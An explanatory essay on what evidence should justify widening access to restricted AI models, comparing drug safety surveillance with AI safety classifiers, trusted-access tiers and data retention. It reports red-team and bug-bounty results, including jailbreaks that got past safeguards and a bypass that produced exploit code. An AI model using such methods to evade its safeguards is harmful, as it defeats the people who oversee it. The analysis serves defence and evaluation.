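# What post-deployment evidence should justify widening access to a restricted AI model

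## What restricted models are, and what drug safety can offer

A restricted AI model is a model, or a version of one, that only approved people may use, or whose riskiest abilities the developer blocks for most users. Developers restrict models mainly because of risks in cybersecurity and biology, where the same skill can be used for good or harm, a problem known as dual use. For example, a model that helps a security team find and fix a flaw in its software can also help a criminal exploit that flaw. For this reason, the generally available Claude models block most cybersecurity work, as Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains.

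A developer that restricts a model has to decide later, after seeing how people use it, whether to relax, keep or tighten the restriction. Drug regulators have long faced a similar decision. They approve a medicine on limited evidence, watch what happens to patients, and change the terms of use when they learn something new. AI developers can borrow the regulators' tested vocabulary and learn from their successes and failures, though the two cases differ in important ways.

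### How a developer restricts a model

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the AI company Anthropic released together on 9 June 2026, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone may use Fable 5. Anthropic first gave Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, to the members of Project Glasswing, a group of cyber defenders and operators of critical software. It also planned a version for selected biology researchers that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones. Writing software exploits is therefore a gated capability, meaning one that every version of the model has but that Anthropic blocks by default and opens only under conditions. Anthropic kept this arrangement in November, when *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again described one model under two names.

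Safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems, monitor Fable 5's traffic and block what they classify as dangerous. At launch they covered three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. When a classifier flags a request, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told of the switch. This is called fallback, and it gives the user a usable answer instead of a refusal.

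Anthropic reported from early data that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. This figure measures how often the classifiers acted, not how often anyone attempted harm. Anthropic had tuned the classifiers to be cautious and expected false positives, which are harmless requests wrongly flagged. In biology and chemistry it let most requests fall back, so a routine question from a genetics laboratory could be counted alongside an attempt to design a pathogen. Harmful requests that the classifiers miss are harder to see. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak opens a whole class of blocked behaviour. If a jailbreak got past the classifiers, the session would be counted among the 95% with no fallback.

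Other restrictions depend on who is using the model. A trusted access programme gives vetted people or organisations a model with fewer blocks, usually in return for identity checks and monitoring.

A developer can also give users a model's finished results without giving them access to the model. Since August 2026, business customers have been able to scan their own software with Claude Security. Mythos 5 scans the code in the background and returns a list of flaws, each with a severity rating and a suggested fix that a human must approve. The customer never prompts Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) justifies this design on the grounds that most of the danger arises when a malicious user can steer the model directly, and someone who receives only a patch or an alert cannot ask for an exploit. The company applies the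 same test to outside firms that build on its models. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a firm may apply to offer a defensive product if its customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Firms cannot yet apply to offer products that let customers prompt the model.

### Ways to widen access

A developer can widen access by admitting more users, blocking fewer requests, offering the same users a stronger model, or sharing a model's results with people who cannot use it directly. Evidence that supports one of these steps may have little relevance to another.

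Project Glasswing widened access by admitting more users. It began in April 2026 with about 50 organisations and grew to roughly 200, as Tolomia reported in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (2026). The expansion did not depend on classifiers. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards good enough to keep people from misusing the model's cyber abilities. The evidence that matters here is about people, namely who the applicants are, how well they protect their accounts from theft, and what earlier members did with the model. Good conduct by the first 50 organisations helps predict how the next 150 will behave only to the extent that the two groups are similar. The partners had also found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, which is good evidence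 of benefit but does not show whether anyone misused the model.

To justify blocking fewer requests, a developer needs evidence about the filter. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. The users were still the general public. To judge such a change, a developer needs to know what people were asking when the old filter stopped them, and what a determined attacker could get past the new one. Complaints from scientists show how the old filter got in their way, but they provide little evidence about the new filter's risk.

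When users move to a stronger model, their record still counts, but it covers only what they did with weaker ones. Glasswing members could move from Claude Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 in June. By 1 September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) had reported a further upgrade, with Fable 5.1 for everyone and Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners. Each upgrade can change the model's uplift, which is how much it adds to an attacker's abilities beyond what other available tools provide. Months of use without misuse of the old version cannot show how much uplift the new one gives, so the developer has to test the new model and check that safeguards built for the old one still work.

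When people receive only a model's results, the weak points are in the product. A customer might hide instructions to the model in the code it scans, or submit another company's software to get a list of its unpatched flaws. These risks matter more as such products spread. In October, Anthropic (2026) launched another, which gives open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models.

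Developers often take several of these steps together. When Anthropic added Mythos 5 to Claude Security in August, it also promised vetted defenders fewer blocks on other Claude models and continued to expand Glasswing. If misuse had risen that autumn, investigators would have struggled to tell which change caused it.

### Why regulators watch drugs after approval

Drug trials before approval are too small and too selective to reveal rare harms. They usually enrol fewer than 3,000 people and last no more than a year, according to *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics*, and they leave out many of the patients doctors will later treat, such as pregnant women, people with other illnesses and people who take several medicines. *Pharmacovigilance in Israel* notes that millions may take a drug once it is on sale. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has about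 a 74% chance of including no cases, while a million patients would produce about 100.

Such surprises are common. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved 222 new therapeutics between 2001 and 2010, and 32% of them later had a safety event, meaning a withdrawal for safety reasons, a new boxed warning on the label or a public safety notice. The figure comes from *FDA's Postmarketing Drug Safety Surveillance System*, a training lecture by Swank, a pharmacist at the agency. The rate was higher among drugs that the FDA approved through its accelerated route or close to a regulatory deadline.

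The basic unit of this surveillance is the adverse event, a harmful event that follows use of a product, whether or not the product caused it. FDA's *Understanding CDER's Postmarket Safety Surveillance Programs and Public Data* uses "adverse drug reaction" only for events that the drug caused. A spontaneous report describes an event that a patient, a doctor or anyone else chose to report, rather than one that investigators found by systematic search.

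Swank uses a teaching example to show how a report is handled. A 60-year-old man with healthy kidneys starts Drug X for a skin infection. Four days later he arrives at hospital with kidney failure. His doctors stop the drug, and five days later his test results are back to normal. The doctor may report the case to the FDA directly or to the manufacturer. About 95% of reports reached the agency through manufacturers, which, unlike doctors and patients, have a legal duty to report. Because the man was hospitalized, his case counts as serious. If the label does not mention kidney failure, the case is also unexpected, and the manufacturer must send it on an expedited schedule. European countries have their own reporting routes. *Pharmacovigilance workflow in Europe and Italy and pharmacovigilance terminology* describes Italy's, in which a local contact person has seven days to enter the report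 in a national network linked to the European Medicines Agency's database.

At the FDA, the report enters a database, which since March 2026 has been the Adverse Event Monitoring System. The FDA built it to replace seven databases that together took in about 6 million reports a year. Reviewers, mostly pharmacists and physicians, search it for signals. A signal is a pattern that suggests a new or larger risk and calls for investigation, but does not prove a cause. A report's usefulness depends heavily on what the reporter wrote down. Swank compares the case of the 60-year-old with one that a reviewer can do very little with, in which a health worker states only that a man on Drug X developed kidney failure on an unknown date.

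The FDA's investigation of ticagrelor, a drug that heart patients take to prevent clots, began with one published case of complete heart block, a life-threatening failure of the heart's electrical conduction. Reviewers first decided to count only patients whose heart block appeared within a month of starting the drug, and who either recovered after stopping it or stayed on it with a pacemaker. They found 26 such cases in the database and one in the medical literature. In 15 of these patients, the block began within 24 hours of the first dose. Reviewers in such inquiries also ask whether the harm grows with the dose, whether related drugs have the same effect, whether something else could explain it, and whether a biological mechanism is plausible. The FDA added a warning to ticagrelor's label. Its other options range from letters to doctors, through compulsory studies and restricted prescribing,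 to requesting a drug's withdrawal, which it seldom does.

The FDA could not work out from twenty-seven cases how often ticagrelor causes heart block. Doctors report only some of the events they see, and the reports do not include the number of people who took the drug, which is needed to calculate a rate. The FDA fills part of this gap with its Sentinel System, which draws on insurance claims and health records covering more than 300 million people. For ticagrelor, the close timing between the drug and the heart block was enough to justify a warning, a fairly limited measure that left the drug on sale.

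### Where drugs and models differ

The rate of a drug's side effects depends on biology and dosage, and the effects don't become harder to detect when regulators look for them. Some users of an AI model, however, intend to cause harm. They can probe for weak points, wait for a restriction to loosen and disguise a request as honest work, so a low rate of misuse one month is a poor guide to the next. Drug regulators also deal with misuse. Swank describes heart problems in people who took very high doses of loperamide, a common remedy for diarrhoea. In that case the drug injured the people who misused it, whereas misuse of an AI model can injure others. AI developers also have fewer established methods for dealing with misuse. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods for foreseeing misuse of advanced models are still immature,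 and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways in which people might misuse their systems.

A single event can also do more harm with an AI model than with a drug. Each ticagrelor case injured one patient, and the FDA could act after 27 cases. One successful attack on a hospital network or a power grid could injure many people at once, so a developer that waited for a series of such attacks would act too late. For the most serious harms, it has to rely more on near misses, blocked attempts and deliberate tests.

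Evidence about models also goes out of date quickly. A ticagrelor tablet is the same substance from one year to the next, so old reports keep their value. Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, was suspended, and was back by 1 July with a new classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocked the jailbreak technique behind the suspension in over 99% of cases. The looser biology filter followed in August, Fable 5.1 by the start of September, and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. In five months the public had used five combinations of model and safeguards, none for as long as a typical drug trial.

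An AI developer can get much better data on use than a drug maker, which knows how many packets it sold but seldom who took the tablets or what happened next. The developer can log every use. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of their class for 30 days, with exemptions for some organisations, and uses it to detect attacks that spread over many requests and to find false positives. Such logs supply the denominator that drug-safety reports lack, but they don't show what the user did with the model's answer. They may also be deleted before they are needed. If a company discovers an intrusion in October, for example, Anthropic may have deleted the relevant conversation in August.

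### Four views on what should decide

People who agree that some models need restricting disagree about what evidence would justify widening access. Some think a developer should release a capability only after its safeguards have withstood sustained attack by skilled testers. Others would widen access gradually for verified users as they build a record of proper use. A third group focuses on uplift. They would compare the model with what attackers already have, and relax a restriction once it no longer denies them much. Still others care most that outside bodies collect the evidence, because a developer profits from a finding that wider access is safe.

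## The view that safeguards must first withstand attack

A developer that judges its safeguards by real misuse can learn that they are too weak only after someone has been harmed. If it pays skilled people to attack the safeguards, it can find out beforehand. It can run these tests at any time, repeat them for every new model, and focus them on the most dangerous abilities, which honest users may never use. A month of public use without incident is harder to interpret, because perhaps no skilled attacker tried to misuse the model. People who hold this view would use records of real use mainly to find what the tests missed.

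The argument is strongest when a developer opens a model to everyone, because the developer cannot check who the users are and must rely almost entirely on safeguards to prevent misuse. Anthropic was in this position in the spring of 2026.

### From the April condition to the June release

When Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to Project Glasswing in April, it hoped to eventually offer similarly capable models to all its users. In June, it restated its condition for doing so: it first had to build safeguards "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse". Because this condition concerned only the safeguards, good conduct by Glasswing members could not satisfy it. The condition set no numerical threshold, such as a minimum number of testing hours or a maximum rate of successful attacks.

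Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, less than three months after it had considered all existing safeguards insufficient, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* noted. In the month before launch, the company moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

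Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes a cybersecurity safeguard in which a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activity. Anything suspicious goes to a second AI model, and the two results together determine whether the system blocks the conversation. Anthropic trained this classifier on examples of harmful exchanges and on attacks from its own automated testers. It gave extra weight to long, multi-step tasks because widespread abuse depends on them.

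Anthropic then wrote a set of realistic attack tasks, such as exploiting a known flaw or building ransomware, and asked testers to get the model to complete them. It chose tasks that its older models Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually finish. If Fable 5 failed at one, the likely reason was the safeguards and not a lack of skill. These were the main results at launch:

| Tester | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
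|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Claude Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two that worked on one task each |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single harmful questions; some steps of longer tasks |
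| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards | Two efforts of about five days each | A working exploit for a Firefox flaw and some simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | Single requests, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques | No compliance |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns a run | 5% of tasks completed, against 57% for Opus 4.8 |

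A bug bounty pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find. In its launch announcement, Anthropic cited more than 1,000 hours of bounty testing without a universal jailbreak, but that testing was on Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5. The result is still relevant because Opus 4.8 carried the same classifier as Fable 5 and a probe built from the same data, though Anthropic acknowledged that the two defences were not identical. Anthropic also noted that participants could not automate their attacks through the programming interface or rewind a conversation after a block, and that identity checks and a short schedule limited the number of attempts on Fable 5 itself. Anthropic's automated attacker makes up for some of these limits, since it could rewind and restart any number of times within its 400 turns.

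The most impressive-looking result in the table, the unnamed partner's zero, covers only requests made in a single message using jailbreak techniques that were already public. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, developed a new technique and within a few hours was getting answers to single harmful questions. In about two more days it extended the technique to longer tasks, where the model sometimes carried out several harmful steps but did not reliably finish. The institute warned against treating these times as a measure of the safeguards' strength, because it had to adapt its methods to an unfamiliar setting. It was still improving the attack when Anthropic released the model, and thought the changes might succeed.

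Anthropic also ran a standard exploit-writing benchmark with the safeguards on, and the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs. This is good evidence that the classifiers recognise ordinary attack work, but it is little evidence of whether they recognise disguised work.

All of this evidence came from tests. The only launch figure from people using the model was the fallback rate, which was under 5% of sessions. Anthropic did not say whose sessions it had counted, but they cannot have been the general public's, because it published the figure on launch day. The figure was evidence that the safeguards were tolerable for most users, which is a separate condition for release from withstanding attack.

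### The safety margin

Any classifier that separates harmless requests from dangerous ones will block some harmless requests and let some dangerous ones through. Anthropic sets the cutoff so that a request has to look clearly safe to get through. It calls the band of probably harmless requests that it blocks the "safety margin". A wider margin means more false positives and fewer misses. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much wider than in any earlier launch.

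After Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic set out what the margin contains in cybersecurity. It sorts requests into four groups:

- prohibited uses, such as ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems;
- high-risk dual use, such as writing exploits and penetration testing, in which professionals break into a system with its owner's permission;
- low-risk dual use, such as scanning public systems, or finding flaws that other models could also find;
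- benign use, such as debugging and repairing known flaws.

Anthropic intends to block everything in the first two groups. The margin also covers a large fraction of the third group and some of the fourth.

The margin also helps protect against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks unlock one narrow behaviour, and if that behaviour lies inside the margin, the attacker gains little. By 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, Amazon researchers had achieved its first publicised bypass, getting the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Their report led to the June suspension. In Anthropic's view, the bypass fell inside the margin because it unlocked only routine defensive work that the filter blocked out of caution. Anthropic still trained a new classifier to stop the technique, accepting that it would flag more harmless requests during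 ordinary coding and debugging. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong.

How much a wide margin hinders users depends on their field. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* gives results from Vals AI, which ran Fable 5 through its test suite with blocked questions passed to Opus 4.8. Counting the blocked questions as failures instead lowered the overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but it lowered the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%. The filters must have stopped Fable 5 on more than a third of those questions. Safeguards that trigger in under 5% of sessions on average can still make the model close to useless for some scientists. Security specialists also complained.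 SC Media reported that one of them, Matt Suiche, said even asking the model to "write secure code" set off the safeguards.

Anthropic does not use the same margin for every model. Claude Opus 5, released in July, finds software flaws nearly as well as Mythos 5 but is much worse at turning them into exploits. Anthropic gave it looser classifiers and expected them to intervene about 85% less often than on Fable 5, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs*. This is a reasonable way to set a margin, because a harmful request that gets past the classifiers does less damage when the model is less dangerous.

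### The biology update of August 2026

The attack tests in Anthropic's launch announcement all concerned cybersecurity. In biology, the company relied instead on blocking almost every query. It had reason to be careful, because it concluded in its June system card that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups trying to develop weapons. It also concluded that the model could not yet replace the rare experts such work requires, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

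Anthropic narrowed the block on 7 August after several weeks of work, described in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Staff first rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, to describe harmless uses in much more detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still responded to harmful and dual-use research.

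Anthropic measured the fall of about 85% in biology fallbacks in its own testing across its products. Fable 5 could now help people interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms and study biology, and support health professionals with clinical tasks. Requests involving virology, toxicology or molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. This left Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development, and Anthropic promised to serve people doing that work through vetted access.

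The main text of the announcement does not give the rate at which the new classifier misses dangerous requests. Anthropic wrote only that the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. It did not report any attempts by outside testers to get past the new version.

The fall in fallbacks doesn't show whether the filter now misses more dangerous requests. In an example with invented numbers, Fable 5 receives 10,000 biology requests, ten of them dangerous, and the old filter blocks all ten along with 2,000 harmless ones. Anthropic could raise the threshold for blocking, so that the filter blocks only 300 harmless requests but misses two dangerous ones. Or it could retrain the filter to tell the two kinds apart better, so that it blocks 300 harmless requests and still blocks all ten dangerous ones. Total blocks fall from 2,010 to 308 in the first case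 and to 310 in the second, about 85% either way. Anthropic says that its classifier became better at telling benign from dual-use requests, which would make the update resemble the second case. The retraining makes that plausible, but only a count of misses could confirm it.

In August, Anthropic applied the 85% figure to biology-related fallbacks in general, which could include dangerous requests the old filter used to stop. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published on 1 September, applies the figure to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. The September wording is more reassuring about what the filter now lets through, but neither version gives a miss rate.

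Anthropic published more about cybersecurity. Fable 5.1 may search source code for flaws, which Fable 5's safeguards had often prevented. It still may not write exploits or search compiled programs, tasks that help attackers more than defenders. Anthropic told users of its coding tool to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 also reports on misses. The classifiers caught so many of the harmful examples in one collection that the test could hardly show further improvement. To measure false positives, Anthropic sampled real cybersecurity traffic from two older models and had an AI grader pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked far fewer of these than Fable 5 had.

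Outside testers also attacked the looser version. Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI safeguards, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak or getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. An automated attacker built by Gray Swan, another testing company, tried 200 harmful or dual-use questions on the model and got useful information on two, both dual-use.

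This is a better basis for loosening a filter than the August announcement offered, because real traffic showed what honest users ask for and attack tests showed what a hostile user might get. The test of harmful examples is the weakest part. Once a classifier reaches the maximum score, the test can no longer show whether the next version is better or worse, and examples collected in advance leave out disguises that nobody has thought of yet. For biology, the same card mainly reports what the model can do with its safeguards off. Those results help estimate how much harm would follow if a harmful request got through, but not how often that happens.

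### Few testers, many attackers

Critics of this approach can point out that a thousand members of the public who each spend an hour attacking Fable 5 would match the whole effort of the public bug bounty, and Anthropic itself expects criminals with money at stake to try. Testers also lose interest. The private bounty was so difficult that Anthropic began paying participants by the hour to keep them engaged. Unlike bounty participants, who have a reason to report any jailbreak they find, criminals have a reason to keep theirs secret. The Amazon finding gives the objection some support because, although the bypass may have been minor, the tests before release had not led Anthropic to close it.

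Anthropic concedes much of this. At launch it said that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make the remaining ones so "slow and costly" that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale. It expected the classifiers to hold for several days against continuous attack by top experts, and backed them with other defences, including later analysis of usage patterns. After the suspension it added a programme through which outside researchers can report jailbreaks, and began setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It also drafted a five-level severity scale to help decide how urgently to respond. A jailbreak scores higher if it adds more to an attacker's abilities, works on more kinds of task, takes less effort to use, or is easier to find.

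This is a sensible goal, more modest than reliably preventing misuse, and it calls for different evidence. If attackers will eventually get through, safety depends on whether the developer notices them before they do serious damage. The developer therefore needs to know how long a break takes and how long detection takes. In the June tests, the institute needed hours to get single answers and days to get parts of longer tasks, which gives some idea of how long a break takes. The launch announcement gave no figure for detection time. A developer could measure it by having testers attack from ordinary-looking accounts without warning the monitoring staff, and timing how long the staff take to notice.

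The reply also works better for cybersecurity than for biology. A criminal who wants to break into hundreds of companies has to keep using the model, and each use gives the developer another chance to catch the attack. A skilled group working on a pathogen might need only a few good answers, and closing its account afterwards would not take them back. Detecting misuse later is therefore less useful in biology, and the filter's miss rate matters more. Without a published rate, the best reason to accept the August update is that Anthropic kept virology, toxicology and molecular design blocked.

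## The view that access should grow with verified users and their record

In cybersecurity, defenders and attackers often ask a model for the same thing. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which a user might type in order to repair the flaws or to exploit them. The code may also belong to someone else. A filter that checks only the wording cannot distinguish these cases, however well the developer trains it. The user's identity and what they did with earlier answers may be better evidence.

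In a hypothetical case, 1,000 strangers send a model the same request for a working exploit, and 50 of them are criminals. Because the requests are identical, a filter must either block all of them, refusing 950 honest people, or allow all of them, helping 50 criminals. If the developer first checks identities and rejects 45 of the criminals and 50 of the honest applicants, 905 people remain, and the criminals' share falls from 5% to about 0.6%. But the five remaining criminals now face fewer blocks, so the developer still has to monitor approved users and remove those who misuse the model.

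This approach also eases the problem that a wide safety margin creates, because a developer can keep strict filters for the public and relax them for professionals, much as drug regulators let only certified doctors prescribe some risky medicines. OpenAI made the fullest case for it in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (April 2026). The company argued that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model. It wanted to use objective checks, automated where possible, to decide who gets access, because it did not think any company should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

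### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber in February as a pilot alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model whose safeguards sometimes hindered honest security work. Individuals could verify their identity, and companies could request access for a whole team. Researchers who needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only scheme. Approved users still could not use the model to steal data, make malware or test systems without permission. OpenAI then wanted few people to need the programme. It also planned, according to its developer page *Cyber Safety*, to move safety checks from whole accounts to individual requests in most cases.

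By 14 April OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software. It added higher tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves. People in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses less and can analyse compiled programs without their source code. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* contrasted this plan with Anthropic's much narrower release of Claude Mythos Preview that month. It quoted Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, as saying "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers".

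OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of what each access level allowed in May. A user asks for a working demonstration of a published flaw in React, a common toolkit for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declines and offers safer help, such as a scanner that checks for vulnerable versions. For a verified user, the same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but declines to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, builds the attack and tests it on the practice server. OpenAI did not intend this version to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, so the difference lay mostly in how far the company trusted the user.

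In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue removed the outer filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's main model, but kept the refusals trained into the model. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as building chains of exploits or bypassing logins. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% under Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red users can reach, completed 95.0%, so access to help with the most dangerous work depended almost entirely on admission to Red.

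Blue now unlocks less on the newest models. According to OpenAI, by the end of November Blue users had fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but generally faced the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. An organisation needs Red to relax those safeguards, and individuals cannot apply for it. GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, requires another approval. A user trusted with an older model therefore does not automatically get the same freedom with a stronger one.

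OpenAI considers each applicant's identity and intended use, the risks, and how much the applicant could strengthen security for others. A commercial contract does not guarantee approval. Approved users may work only on systems they own or have permission to test, and may not resell access or build it into products for customers. The programme's overview does not specify a penalty for breaking these rules.

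### Anthropic's programmes

Anthropic started by giving a small group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and offered participants up to $100 million in usage credits.

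The roughly 150 organisations that joined in June came from more than 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and health care. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements to get access. Anthropic said they had in common the damage that a successful attack on their code could do, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. An organisation can pass this test of need without any record of using the model. Anthropic also argued that time was short, because it expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months and thought they might release them without adequate safeguards.

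On 6 October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which had offered a single level of access, into three tiers. Glasswing members moved to the highest tier and did not need new approval for the current models. The tiers of the two companies' programmes compare as follows:

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant for | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies and governments | Malware analysis, incident response, sorting and checking flaws | Usually standard safeguards on the newest models |
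| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security assessments and vulnerability research | GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that flaws are real | Individual access covers one person |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | Penetration testing and exploit development | Up to 75 users |
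| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | Attack tests on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Up to 25 users |

Individuals applying to Anthropic for Defense Access must provide a government photo ID and describe their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Red Team Access requires evidence of professional standing. A testing firm can show an accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller firm without such proof can qualify if it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers and provides a recent client reference or a redacted report. Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they are authorized to test critical systems and explain which tasks Red Team Access still blocks.

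Every tier prohibits extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage and the mass destruction of data. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It can also remove an organisation that uses the programme to serve customers without approval.

Some honest defenders will be ineligible for reasons unrelated to their conduct. When deciding eligibility, Anthropic considers the legal environment in which an organisation operates, including the risk that someone could force the organisation to share its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

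The biology safeguards stay on in every tier of cyber verification. Anthropic verifies biology users separately, through its Life Sciences Verification Program. Checks before entry matter more in biology because detecting misuse afterwards helps less.

Both companies' methods for checking identity are more developed than their methods for rewarding good conduct. Neither company's published conditions require applicants for a higher tier to show a period of clean use at a lower one, though OpenAI's broad term "trust verification" could include this. Conduct more clearly counts against users than for them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra explains that the company trained the model to be able to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk.

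### Keeping the data that a record needs

A developer can judge conduct only if it can connect a user's requests over time. One person might ask how a company's login system works, then which software the company runs, and a week later how to exploit an old version of that software. Taken alone, each question could come from a researcher. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes other patterns that a check on single requests can miss, such as repeated probing of safeguards and coordination between accounts.

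This is why Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention rule with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Consumer plans already stored conversations, so the change affected businesses that had negotiated zero data retention, under which the provider stores nothing after answering. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned these businesses that they could not opt out and that using the models voided their zero-retention agreements for that traffic. It also relayed Anthropic's assurances that the company would log all human access to the data, not train new models on it, and delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

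Thirty days of records is enough to catch an attack that takes a week or two, but too little to show an account's long-term behavior. Anthropic could keep a note that it flagged an account in July, but a missing note would show only that its detector at the time found nothing.

Businesses objected to Anthropic's data retention rule, and on 19 August OpenAI previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing. Automated systems look for patterns across a customer's requests while the content stays on the customer's own infrastructure, or in encrypted storage to which only the customer holds the keys. OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert but not the conversation. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presented the two policies as rivals. Anthropic dropped its rule for some customers less than three months after launching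 it. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* attributed the reversal to pressure from enterprises.

Anthropic's replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, will let eligible organisations store the data in cloud infrastructure they control, but it is not yet generally available. Until it is, organisations with an exemption can use the Cyber Verification Program for internal work with zero retention. Everyone else in the programme must let Anthropic retain their data and, by default, let its staff review automated safety flags.

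The exemption leaves a gap in the evidence, because an exempt organisation can use Mythos with fewer blocks while Anthropic stores none of the conversations that would show how the organisation behaved. Classifiers can still screen each request as it arrives, but Anthropic has to rely much more on its original decision to trust the customer.

OpenAI's system reduces this gap but makes it harder to tell whether an alert is a false positive, because staff cannot read the flagged conversation unless the customer shares it. A company that is itself misusing the model has no reason to share it, unlike one whose account has been stolen, so OpenAI would have to act on the alert alone. Customers with zero retention must set up Private Safety Processing before they use GPT-6 Cyber, so OpenAI may have only alerts and no text even for its most restricted cyber model.

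### What the discovered flaws show

The claimed benefits of wider access are large and go beyond the more than 10,000 flaws that the first Glasswing partners found. OpenAI reported in April that Codex Security, its tool for scanning code, had contributed to fixing more than 3,000 critical and high-severity flaws. In August it said that GPT-5.6-Cyber had helped its researchers find more than 400 flaws in the kernel, or core, of a popular operating system. SpecterOps, a security firm with early access, said the model had taken less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not solved in weeks of intermittent effort.

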